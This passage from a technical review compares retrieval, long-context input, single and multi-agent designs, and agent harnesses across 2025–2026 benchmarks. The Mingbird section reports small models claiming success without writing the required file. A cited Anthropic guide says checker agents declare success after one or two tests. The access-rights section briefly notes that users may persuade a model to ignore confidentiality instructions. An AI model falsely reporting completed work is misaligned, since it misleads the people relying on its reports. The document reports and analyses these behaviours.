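| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 47.6% | 64.8% | 13.9% |

Claude Opus 4 scored so low on whole novels because most of them exceeded its 200,000-token limit, and Du and colleagues counted those questions as failures. On books that fit, reading the full text scored on average 10.9 points higher than searching once and 4.4 points higher than searching repeatedly.

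All three methods did worse on longer books. Accuracy fell by 6.8 points with one search, 5.5 with repeated searches and 6.3 with the whole novel between the set of novels under 128,000 tokens and the full set, which includes novels of up to a million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception and read long novels as accurately as short ones.

The retrieval setup was weak. It retrieved only three passages of 512 tokens each, about 0.6% of an average English novel in the set, and a question about a character's motives may depend on scenes hundreds of pages apart. Retrieving twenty passages might have closed part of the gap.

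A test on factory safety manuals gave a similar result. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models on 162 questions about three machines. With all three manuals in the prompt, the models answered 73.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.4% using embedding search, but each question cost 26 times as much. The cheaper model with all three manuals (70.4%) also scored higher than the more expensive model with search (67.3%).

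Training can widen this advantage. *LongR* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to find and use evidence inside a long prompt. On LongBench v2, a set of hard questions about long documents, the model scored higher than both a method that searches once and one that searches repeatedly.

Other tests favour retrieval. In *UNREAL* (2026), accuracy with the full text in the prompt dropped sharply as the text grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, while accuracy with retrieval stayed much steadier. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that most models checked facts less accurately with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens of text than with 2,000, even though the text always contained the evidence. But when *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) gave both methods about the same amount of text, which one did better depended strongly on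 the model.

Long input can therefore replace retrieval where the collection fits, the model reads long text well and the answer draws on many places at once. Most of these tests used small models or models from 2025, so they probably understate what the flagship models of late 2026 can do. But input size is still a hard limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a maximum input of 922,000 tokens for that model, whereas *UNREAL* selected evidence from 100 million tokens.

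### Models that run their own searches

According to the search company Elastic, early pipelines fetched passages for every question, whether or not it needed them, and didn't check whether they helped. Many products now give the model search tools and let it decide when and what to search. When asked about the burst pipe, the insurer's agent might search the policy for "empty", find nothing useful, try "unoccupied", then open the exclusions page and an amendment it refers to. The agent stops when it judges that it has enough information.

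Coding agents made this change early. jxnl.co's *why i stopped using rag for coding agents and you should too* (2025) quotes a developer at Cline, a coding agent company, who had built a popular RAG tool but became "the number one advocate against using RAG" at the company. He argued that code is logical and structured, so an agent does better by exploring it directly than by searching for similar passages.

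Anthropic's Claude Code made the same change. In an exchange shown in a talk at an AI Engineer conference, its creator, Boris Cherny, wrote that early versions used RAG with a local vector database but that search run by the model worked better. *Claude Code Doesn't Index Your Codebase*, a post on Vadim's blog, quotes another Claude engineer as saying that this kind of search won "by a lot, and this was surprising". According to the blog, Cherny's other reasons were simplicity and fewer problems with security, privacy, reliability and out-of-date indexes.

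Neither statement comes with figures, and code is unusually well suited to plain search. A function has one exact name, which appears wherever the program uses it, and files change with every edit, so an index is soon out of date. A company's letters, by contrast, may describe the same event as a leak, a flood or an escape of water. hamel.dev's *Is RAG dead?* notes that the argument against RAG for coding agents concerned simple vector search. Claude Code still retrieves text and gives it to a model, which meets the original definition of RAG.

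### Grep against embeddings

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with embedding search for agents answering 116 questions about long conversation histories. It tested ten pairings of five models and four harnesses. When search results appeared directly in the conversation, grep scored higher in every pairing, by 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points. When the harness wrote the results to a file that the model had to open, embedding search scored higher in five of the ten. With grep, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness scored 93.1% when results appeared in the conversation and 55.2% when they were written to a file, although the search was the same.

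These results are not strong evidence that grep is the better search method. The questions are often about exact dates, counts and stated preferences, which suit word matching. In one of the harnesses, even the "grep" runs began with 15 results from embedding search. The paper's two experiments also produced different results. With the full histories, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 76.7% with grep in one experiment and 94.0% in the other. In another harness, the better search method for that model differed between the two experiments.

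*Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), a later test on code, kept the model fixed and changed only the search tool. Four very different tools scored within about 0.04 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, too close to rank. The model's choice of file limited the agent's performance. In a separate comparison on 30 questions, one model got four exactly right and another got nine. That sample is tiny, but it also suggests that once a model runs the search, its judgement may matter more than the index.

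Embedding search can also help when it doesn't determine the final evidence. In *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), embedding search first produces a ranked list of documents, and the model then searches within them using a grep-like command. *A-RAG* (2026) gives a model keyword search and embedding search as tools. Both designs keep the specialist embedding model but drop the fixed sequence of steps around it.

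### Which parts a better model can remove

Older systems often used separate components to rewrite the user's question into a better query, rank the retrieved passages, and decide how many to pass on. An agent that can search again does much of this work itself. In Du and colleagues' test, at least one model could answer 72.6% of the questions that no model had answered correctly after a single search.

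The benefit of repeated searching depends on how well the model searches. With one search, the models scored between 43.5% and 52.3%. With repeated searches, they scored between 40.3% and 64.8%, and DeepSeek's R1 did worse than it had with one. Models that tended to guess when evidence was missing also tended to do badly, probably because they stopped searching too soon.

Repeated searching also costs more, because the model rereads earlier results at each step. Over eight searches in this set-up, the model reads about 55,000 tokens of retrieved text, including rereads, which costs 44 cents at Fable 5.2's full price. One search costs just over a cent, and reading a 250,000-token novel costs $2.

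The separate embedding model may also disappear. *UNREAL* uses one language model both to rank passages and to answer from them, and it outperformed the other retrieval methods it was compared with. The passages are still stored in a collection outside the model, for three reasons that have little to do with the model's capability.

Retrieval can supply facts newer than a model's training data. GPT-6 Astra's training data ends on April 30, 2026, so it has no information about a policy amendment from November unless someone supplies it. A retrieval index needs updating too, but replacing one document takes seconds.

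**Access rights.** Ordinary code can keep one customer's file out of another's reply by checking permissions before a search returns anything, so the model never receives the forbidden text. Instructing the model not to reveal text already in the prompt is much weaker protection, because the model may misread the instruction or a user may persuade the model to ignore it. Long input needs the same check when a program assembles the prompt, and an agent with grep needs it on every file it can open.

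**Citations that a reader can check.** If a reply quotes clause 14 of the policy, code can confirm that the words are there and a customer can read the rest of the clause. A model answering from memory can name clause 14 as well, but someone then has to find the document to test the claim. (A genuine quotation may still fail to support the conclusion, so this check is only a start.)

All three are reasons to keep documents outside the model, but none requires embeddings, a ranking stage or a fixed order. A long prompt assembled from the right files would address them too.

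### Could continual training replace the document store?

If a model could absorb each new document as it arrived, the freshness argument would weaken. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the model knew before. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) separates the two effects:

change in accuracy = share of answers gained − share of answers lost

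A model that gains correct answers on 12% of questions and loses them on 9% improves by three points on average, but customers whose questions are among the 9% get worse answers.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model can avoid forgetting if it has enough capacity and keeps reviewing old material, which it can generate itself. Most of its experiments, however, used models of up to 46 million parameters, far smaller than commercial ones. *When to Review* (2026) uses the method behind flashcard apps, bringing back hard examples sooner than ones the model remembers well.

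In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill and Kirkby (2026) came closer to what a document store does by writing invented facts into a Qwen model one at a time. The model could use a fact more flexibly after training on 24 different restatements of it than after repeated training on the same statement in two formats. Whether it kept an earlier fact depended on the data used to teach the later ones. A document store doesn't need restatements, and adding one document leaves the others unchanged.

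Better methods may solve this for facts that stay true for months, but access rights look much harder. O'Neill and Kirkby found that when a model stopped giving an earlier fact in its answers, traces of the fact remained in the probabilities it assigned to words. A company that trains on a customer's file therefore can't assume that later training will delete it. A single set of parameters also can't hold different knowledge for different users. A company with ten groups of restricted files, each open to only some employees, might need as many as 1,024 versions of the model. It could instead train a small add-on for each group and have code load the permitted ones, but the add-ons would again be an outside store, in a form that is harder to read and correct.

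OpenAI has also stopped accepting new users for its fine-tuning service, which trains its models further on customers' own data, though Google Cloud still lists terms for tuned models. Even if continual training worked perfectly, the insurer would still need to keep its documents so that its customer could look up the relevant clause.

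## Controlled tests of 2025 and 2026: one agent against several

An agent can look up a hospital's prices or an insurer's files itself, or hand part of the job to other agents. In a single-agent system, one loop does the whole task and keeps one record of what it has read and done. In a multi-agent system, several loops divide the task and exchange messages, and each keeps its own record. The loops often run the same general model with different instructions.

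Comparing one agent with several can help settle whether better models remove the reason to split a job into roles. Even a single agent uses outside tools, so the comparison can't show whether products will stop needing outside parts.

### The exchange of June 2025

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published a post against multi-agent designs in June 2025. Anthropic described its own multi-agent research system a day later.

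Cognition objected that dividing a task among agents loses context. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan, compares a divided task to a game of telephone. In its example, one agent builds the scenery for a copy of the video game Flappy Bird and another builds the bird. Each has to guess at the other's choices, so the finished parts may not match. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* quotes Cognition's principle: "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." A single agent makes all the choices and has a record of them.

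In Anthropic's system, a lead agent plans the research, starts three to five subagents that search at the same time, and combines what they find. Willison (2025), a programmer who had been sceptical of such systems, quotes the main result in the blog post *Anthropic*. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system split up the list, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

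The 90.2% is a relative gain, so it could describe a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. The team also used far more computation. By Anthropic's figures, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. According to ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude*, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from reading more, and a fairer comparison would have given the single agent four times the token budget.

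The two companies disagreed less than it seemed. LangChain points out that reading is easier to do in parallel than writing, and Anthropic's subagents mostly read. Two agents that edit the same program can break it, whereas opening the same web page twice just wastes a little money.

### What better models do to the gain

In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) took multi-agent designs that had done well with OpenAI's early ChatGPT and ran them with a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems, and GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems.

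| Test | Model | One agent | Several agents | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | ChatGPT | 67.0% | 87.7% | 20.7 | 63% |
| HumanEval | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.2% | 93.2% | 3.0 | 31% |
| MBPP | ChatGPT | 52.2% | 68.2% | 16.0 | 33% |
| MBPP | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.6% | 80.8% | 1.2 | 6% |
| GSM8K | ChatGPT | 77% | 85% | 8 | 35% |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.8% | 94.6% | 0.8 | 13% |

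(The paper prints the first gain as 10.7 points and the ChatGPT gain on GSM8K as 9, but its own scores give 20.7 and 8.)

Part of the decline is a ceiling effect, because a model that already gets 93.8% right can gain at most 6.2 points. The last column corrects for this by dividing each gain by the single agent's error rate. By this measure, the benefit still shrinks on all three tests, though less steeply. On HumanEval it halves, while the gain in points falls by six-sevenths.

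The comparison is rough. Gao and colleagues copied the ChatGPT scores from the papers that introduced the team designs, so any differences in prompts and settings are mixed in with the difference between models. HumanEval also has only 164 problems, so three points is about five problems.

In their problem-by-problem comparison, the single agent and the team were both right or both wrong on about 80% of problems. Moving from Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash increased the number that both solved, but hardly changed how many only the team or only the single agent solved. A better model apparently lets both designs solve problems that used to defeat them, and the team doesn't solve a larger share of the remaining problems.

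Some of the team's losses fit Cognition's account. In one programming case, an analyst and a tester suggested so many unlikely inputs that the coding agent wrote incorrect code. In a mathematics debate, one agent found the correct answer, 55, but changed it to 28 after the summary passed to the next round left out its solution.

The exception was AIME, a hard mathematics competition, where teams consistently did better than the single agent but used 220 times as many input tokens and 11 times as many output tokens.

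### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

The largest controlled comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task and design. Every design got the same tools, the same prompts and a matched token budget. Besides a single agent, there were four kinds of team:

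- **Independent.** The agents work alone, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised.** A lead agent hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- **Decentralised.** The agents debate until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid.** A lead agent is in charge, but the others can also message each other.

The centralised design is the closest to Anthropic's research system. Its results, averaged over the models, varied enormously:

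| Benchmark | One agent | Centralised team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The independent team had the worst result on Minecraft, where the score fell from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative drop of 70.0%. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%.

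Records of the runs suggest why. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted it. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. Looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent can already read the inventory, so the first two jobs only used up tokens. In the financial tasks, separate agents could study a company's filings, the regulatory news and the effect on its operations before the lead agent combined the results.

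Single agents scored about the same on financial analysis, web research and command-line work, between 31.8% and 34.9%. Using a centralised team nearly doubled the score on financial analysis, left it unchanged on web research and lowered it by a fifth on command-line work. So whether a team helps seems to depend more on the structure of the task than on how hard a single agent finds it.

Another often-quoted result from this study is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from the tokens in the run records, to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause rather than the number of wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks, centralised teams 53.7% and single agents 53.4%, so the worst ratio of team failures to single-agent failures is about 1.2. The independent team was also a weak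 design, since nothing in it compared the agents' answers or took a vote.

### Where the 45% rule comes from

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing a design: add agents if a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and otherwise don't. The rule comes from a regression that predicts a system's success from the model's capability, the task and the design. Three of its terms involve the number of agents. The rule uses two of them and leaves out the smallest, which concerns duplicated work. On the study's standardised scale, those two put the effect of adding agents at

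0.040 − 0.236 × (single-agent score)

This reaches zero at 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert into a success rate of about 45%.

The threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and values within that range give very different thresholds. The threshold is also close to the single agents' average score, 46.6%. Teams did roughly as well as single agents overall, so a straight line that slopes downwards through the results has to cross zero near that average. The average depends partly on the choice of benchmarks, so a different mix of tasks would probably give a different threshold.

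The full regression explains about 37% of the variation in success on results left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² of 0.373). A version with only model capability, number of tools and number of agents explains 36%. The full version does better at ranking designs, and picks the best one for 87% of held-out combinations. But those combinations come from the same six benchmarks, and the regression predicts success rates poorly on a benchmark it hasn't been fitted to.

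Results from the same benchmark also resemble each other, so the 260 combinations are not independent pieces of evidence. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the −0.236 estimate was no longer statistically significant. The main finding that remained significant was that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher, which is not evidence that adding agents stops improving results.

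### Measuring a gain against its own baseline

Tests of whether strong single agents gain less from teamwork can mislead, because luck alone makes high single-agent scores go with low measured gains. The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's score, so a lucky run that raises the single agent's score by five points lowers the measured gain by five.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, work out the size of this effect. Let β be the true slope, the change in gain for each point of real ability, and let λ be the share of the variation in measured baselines that reflects real ability and not luck. The slope that a simple regression finds approaches

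λβ − (1 − λ)

Suppose real ability has a standard deviation of 20 points and each baseline comes from 20 tasks, as on two of Kim and colleagues' benchmarks. At a success rate of 45%, luck adds error with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so λ is 0.76. Even if teams gave the same true gain at every baseline, the estimated slope would be −0.24, and the gain would appear to shrink by 2.4 points for every ten-point increase in the baseline.

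Kim and colleagues fitted each system's score rather than its gain, so the formula doesn't apply directly to their regression. But the single-agent results appear to enter that regression both as baselines and as outcomes, which could introduce some of the same bias.

Measuring ability and the gain on different tasks avoids this problem. Luck on one set of tasks doesn't carry over to another, so noise can at most hide a real slope. Gao and colleagues' comparison avoids the problem in another way, by using the same tests on successive models, but it is still subject to the ceiling effect.

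### The rule tested on customer service

Yang and Shi applied the 45% rule to customer-service tasks, which none of the earlier benchmarks covered. They used τ²-bench, where one model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The agent has to follow a written policy, and in most cases it passes only if the database or the customer's phone ends up in the right state.

The team had three agents built from the same model. An orchestrator planned the work and talked to the customer, a database agent ran the tools, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. Together they could write up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation contains. Thirteen combinations of model and business type passed the study's basic technical checks.

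The team did worse in twelve of the thirteen comparisons and tied in the other. Across the twelve pairings in the main analysis, the average loss was 28 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 44. In the worst case, Gemini 3 Flash with phone customers fell from 91.3% to 10.7%.

The rule correctly predicted whether the single agent or the team would do better in ten of the twelve pairings that could test it. All ten were above 45%, where always predicting a win for the single agent would have been just as accurate. The rule predicts a win for the team only below 45%, and the team lost both of those pairings, by 13 and 22 points. With no limit on tokens, one of the two teams matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically used, and the other still lost by ten points.

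Yang and Shi also tested whether stronger models lost more from teamwork. To avoid the problem described above, they measured each model's ability on the other two types of business. They found a slope of −0.41, with an interval from −1.51 to +0.68, so the loss might grow steeply with ability or shrink with it. This result does not confirm the trend that Gao and colleagues found.

The 28 points are hard to generalise because the team had a design flaw that a competent builder would have avoided. The orchestrator had to order changes to the database without seeing the descriptions of the tools, which only the database agent had. It named tools that didn't exist in 13% of its orders, and the database agent carried out only 25% of the orders exactly as written. When Yang and Shi showed the orchestrator the descriptions in a small trial, the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders as written,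 but they didn't repeat the full study with this fix.

About three-quarters of the loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. The team was meant mainly to prevent wrongful changes to customers' records, but it made 43 in 1,950 conversations, compared with 55 for the single agents, a difference that could easily be chance. When a different model played the customer, the team scored ten points higher than the single agent in the pairing that had tied.

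So the study is weak evidence about teams in general, but better evidence that the 45% rule needs to be tested again before it is applied to a new kind of work. Customers reveal what they want a little at a time, which makes the job hard to divide in advance.

### Equal budgets

Multi-agent systems have often beaten single agents in comparisons where the multi-agent systems used more computation. Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent used its whole token budget in one line of reasoning, while each of five multi-agent designs split the budget among its agents. According to Yang and Shi's summary, the single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest.

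Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument that an agent that makes perfect use of its context is at least as efficient with information as any team that divides the same work. A message between agents, like a stage in a speech pipeline, can lose information but can't add any.

The argument depends on "perfect use", which real models don't achieve. Their answers often get worse as the context fills with irrelevant material, so an agent that starts with a short context of only relevant material can sometimes do better than one with the full record.

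Yang and Shi also cite Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), who tested teams of agents that software had designed. Most teams did worse than asking one model five times and taking a vote, and they cost up to ten times as much. One set of very hard mathematics problems was the exception, much like AIME in Gao and colleagues' tests.

Equal budgets are the right test of whether dividing the work helps in itself, but not always of which system a buyer should choose. A bank may be willing to pay four times as much for an analysis that a single agent can't produce however long it runs. The buyer should still consider how well a single agent would do with the extra money, since more attempts and longer reasoning also improve results on some tasks.

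### One agent in all the roles

If the roles are useful but the messages between agents lose information, one agent could play every role and keep a single record. Yang and Shi tried this on three pairings. Their combined agent had the same token limit as the team. It planned each step, quoted the relevant policy, drafted an action and reviewed the draft.

| Pairing | Plain single agent | One agent, planning and reviewing | Team |
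|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% |
| Phone company, GPT-5 nano | 32.7% | 27.3% | 19.3% |
| Airline, GPT-5 nano | 42.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

The combined agent beat the team on the phone-customer tasks and tied with it on the airline tasks. Some of its advantage may come from being able to read the tool descriptions rather than from keeping one record. It was not detectably better than the plain single agent in any pairing, and it typically wrote about five times as many tokens. The extra planning and review seem not to have helped in these tasks, whether the team or the combined agent did them.

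Anthropic has since become more cautious about teams of agents. Its guide *Building multi-agent systems*, written after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, describes companies that spent months on elaborate designs and then found that a better prompt for one agent worked equally well. It reports that a team usually uses three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent for the same job. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordinating than on the work. The guide recommends dividing work by the information each part requires, so the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests.

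Combining the roles has limits too. According to the guide, an agent with more than 15 or 20 tools starts to choose badly among them. A single agent that manages customer records, marketing and messaging might have over 40 tools and confuse similar operations on different platforms. Three agents with about a dozen tools each would face easier choices, as long as something sends each request to the right agent. Roles can also conflict, as when one agent has to be both sympathetic to a customer and strict about compliance.

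Anthropic gives no test scores for these limits and expects them to change as models improve. A search function that loads tool descriptions only when the agent needs them already cuts token use by up to 85% and makes it more practical to give one agent many tools.

### Where several agents still help

**Wide searches.** A team of agents has a clear advantage when the parts of a job are independent and together produce more material than one agent can handle well. The S&P 500 task and the financial tasks in Kim and colleagues' study are both like this. Subagents can also keep clutter out of the main record. In Anthropic's example, a subagent looks through more than 2,000 tokens of order history and passes on a summary of 50 to 100 tokens.

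Some of this advantage may be temporary. Anthropic built its research system around a limit of 200,000 tokens, and its models now accept a million. Compressing an agent's record as it goes also lets one agent work for longer. Teams aren't always faster. Anthropic first reported that running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90%, but the later guide warns that teams often take longer than a single agent because they do much more work in total.

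**A separate review agent.** Cognition changed its position on multi-agent systems in 2026. A notice on its website says that a narrower class of them now works, in which extra agents contribute intelligence but only one makes changes. ZenML's summary, *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), describes a separate agent that reviews Devin's code without access to Devin's record of the task. This agent finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe.

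The reviewer needs only the code to do its job, although withholding the rest of the context looks like a reversal of the advice to share it. After hours of work, Devin's context is full of instructions, files and abandoned attempts, and models reason less well with a context like that. The reviewer starts without it and may flag an instruction that Devin accepted. Devin then filters the objections, because it has the user's request in its context.

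Cognition's figures come from its own product and don't show how many of the bugs Devin would have found by reviewing its own work for the same cost. Anthropic recommends using agents that only check work, but warns that they tend to declare success after only one or two tests. It adds that its more capable lead models can increasingly judge subagents' work well enough without a separate checker.

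**Small models in place of a large one.** ZenML describes a 2025 system from Cosine, which builds coding agents for companies that can't send their code outside. Cosine trained smaller models to act as orchestrator and workers, and these matched or beat much larger models while needing 60% less hardware. ZenML's summary doesn't separate the effect of the extra training from that of dividing the work, so the training may account for most of the gain. One of the better recent arguments for specialist models comes from Cognition, which reports that SWE-check, a small model trained only to find bugs, matches Claude Opus 4.6 on its internal tests and runs about ten times as fast.

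Small models without such training do less well. Li and colleagues (2026), cited by Yang and Shi, found that models below a certain level of ability fail to collaborate at all. Cognition let a fast, cheap model consult a stronger one, and found that the cheap model failed to identify when it needed help or what questions to send. The same arrangement worked better with two leading models from different companies, because each was better at some jobs, such as debugging or writing tests. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixtures of strong and weak models on web research. Centralised mixtures scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the strong model, while decentralised mixtures scored two points higher.

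**Training for teamwork.** Most of the teams in these tests were general models given a paragraph of instructions about their roles. Kim and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, which made the comparison fair but may have kept the teams from performing as well as they could. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that multi-agent systems will be nearly everywhere and that developers will train models for them instead of relying on prompts. Cognition blames training for the failure of its cheap model and plans to train later models to consult each other.

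If that works, products could use more agents while their builders design less of the structure. The model would decide when to start copies of itself, what instructions to give them and which answer to accept, much as o3 learned to decide when to search. That would fit the prediction that fixed orders of steps will disappear, even though the system would have more parts.

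## What the software around the model still adds in 2026

Every agent, whether it works alone or with others, runs inside a harness, the software around its model. If better models make outside structure unnecessary, the choice of harness should matter less with each new generation of models. It does on one well-known coding test, but on several other tests the harness still changed scores by 10 to 30 points in 2026, and on one set of puzzle games by much more.

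### Coding with a small harness and a large one

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a system can find and edit the faulty code behind 500 real problems in Python software, and hidden tests check whether each fix works. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gathers published scores for many pairings of model and harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored between 33.6% and 53.6% across six harnesses. However, the lowest score seems to come from an earlier version of the model, and the other five range from 49.0% to 53.6%.

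Comparing the same harnesses over several generations is more useful. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python and leaves most decisions to the model. SWE-agent adds special editing tools, and OpenHands adds a web browser and an interactive Python session.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with tools | OpenHands | Anthropic's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 49.0% | 53.0% | – |
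| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | – | 63.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | – | 77.6% | 80.9% |

SWE-agent's lead over the 100-line harness fell from 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 7.5 with Sonnet 4 and 5.6 with Opus 4. Part of this drop is the ceiling effect again. As a share of the 100-line harness's errors, the lead fell much less, from 22% to 21% to 17%.

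The gap narrows sharply with Opus 4.5, where OpenHands solved 388 problems and the small harness solved 384. But the small harness used extended reasoning for that result, and with a medium setting it scored 74.4%, 3.2 points behind OpenHands. Guo and colleagues warn that published runs differ in such settings, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

Fixed pipelines lost most of their advantage earlier. Agentless always locates the fault, writes a repair and then tests it. With GPT-4o it scored 38.8%, while an early version of SWE-agent, which let the model choose its own steps, scored 23.2%. Agentless's lead fell to 1.8 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a better-equipped SWE-agent. This fits the prediction that fixed sequences of steps will disappear. By 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 82.6% in the 100-line harness, higher than Opus 4.5's earlier score in Anthropic's own harness.

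Other kinds of work show no such convergence. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives agents timed tasks at a computer's command line, where they have to install programs, read error logs and decide when they have finished. For the 20 models run in at least three harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 76.4% in a harness called Meta-Harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's harness and 80.2% in another.

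These gaps overstate what a typical builder would gain. The gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of harnesses people try, and outside teams can tune a harness to a public benchmark. Higher scores can also take many more tokens. With Opus 4.6, Meta-Harness used a median of 755,000 input tokens per attempt, while the plainer Terminus 2 used 79,000 and scored 62.9%. Meta-Harness ran out of time on 7.9% of attempts and Terminus 2 on 18.2%, so as many as ten of the 13.5 points between them could come from finishing more attempts in time.

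### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

The leaderboards compare whatever people chose to submit. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a planned experiment and registered the predictions beforehand. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that take web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models answered 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each, in three harnesses:

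- a plain loop, in which the model alternates between thinking and acting
- a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model
- a planner that writes a complete plan, followed by a fresh call that carries it out

Starace predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the harness. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst harness. It leaves out attempts that crashed because of a bug in handling web pages for Anthropic's models.

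| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Within the Claude family, the prediction holds on the easier questions but fails on the harder ones. There, Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model tested, had the largest gap, scoring 56% in the plain loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace concludes that the gap will not necessarily shrink as models improve.

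That conclusion is probably right, but the 28-point gap is unreliable. The gap for Opus falls to 14 points if crashed attempts count as failures. Excluding them may make the planning harnesses look better than they are, because the crashes occurred in attempts that fetched web pages, and the questions in those attempts could be harder than average.

The harnesses also had different tools. The plain loop had a web browser that the model operated page by page, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Only the two planning harnesses can be compared without this difference, and for Opus their estimated advantages over the plain loop were nearly equal. Most of the 28 points therefore separate harnesses that had different tools. The plain loop averaged 22 tool calls per harder question, against 9 and 6 for the others, which may reflect page-by-page browsing more than the lack of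 planning.

Starace had also intended to let the models reason before answering, but switched this off to control costs. A written plan partly replaces private reasoning, much as Medprompt's instructions did for GPT-4 before OpenAI trained o1. With reasoning on, the models might have planned well enough in the plain loop. The study is good evidence that a published score measures a model and its harness together, but much weaker evidence that the best models of 2026, used as their makers intend, need a planning stage added by someone else.

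Small models still clearly need software around them. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for models with one to nine billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. In other harnesses, such models often stopped early or reported success without writing a file. One harness received no tool calls in 21 of its 72 runs. When a model reports that it has finished, Mingbird checks the working folder and has the model continue if something is missing. Turning off five of its six completion checks lowered the average score by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1, and putting the same requirements in the prompt didn't make up the loss. Wang and Huang argue that large models provide this control themselves, which would explain why 100 lines of code are enough for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench. Their tests don't establish how large a model must be before it no longer needs these checks.

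### ARC-AGI-3: extra parts, or the model as trained?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses.

The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. The model writes notes and chooses which to carry forward, but its private reasoning disappears after each move. The second harness, the "provider adapter", keeps that reasoning from one request to the next. When the record grows too long, it continues from a compressed version. These scores and costs come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

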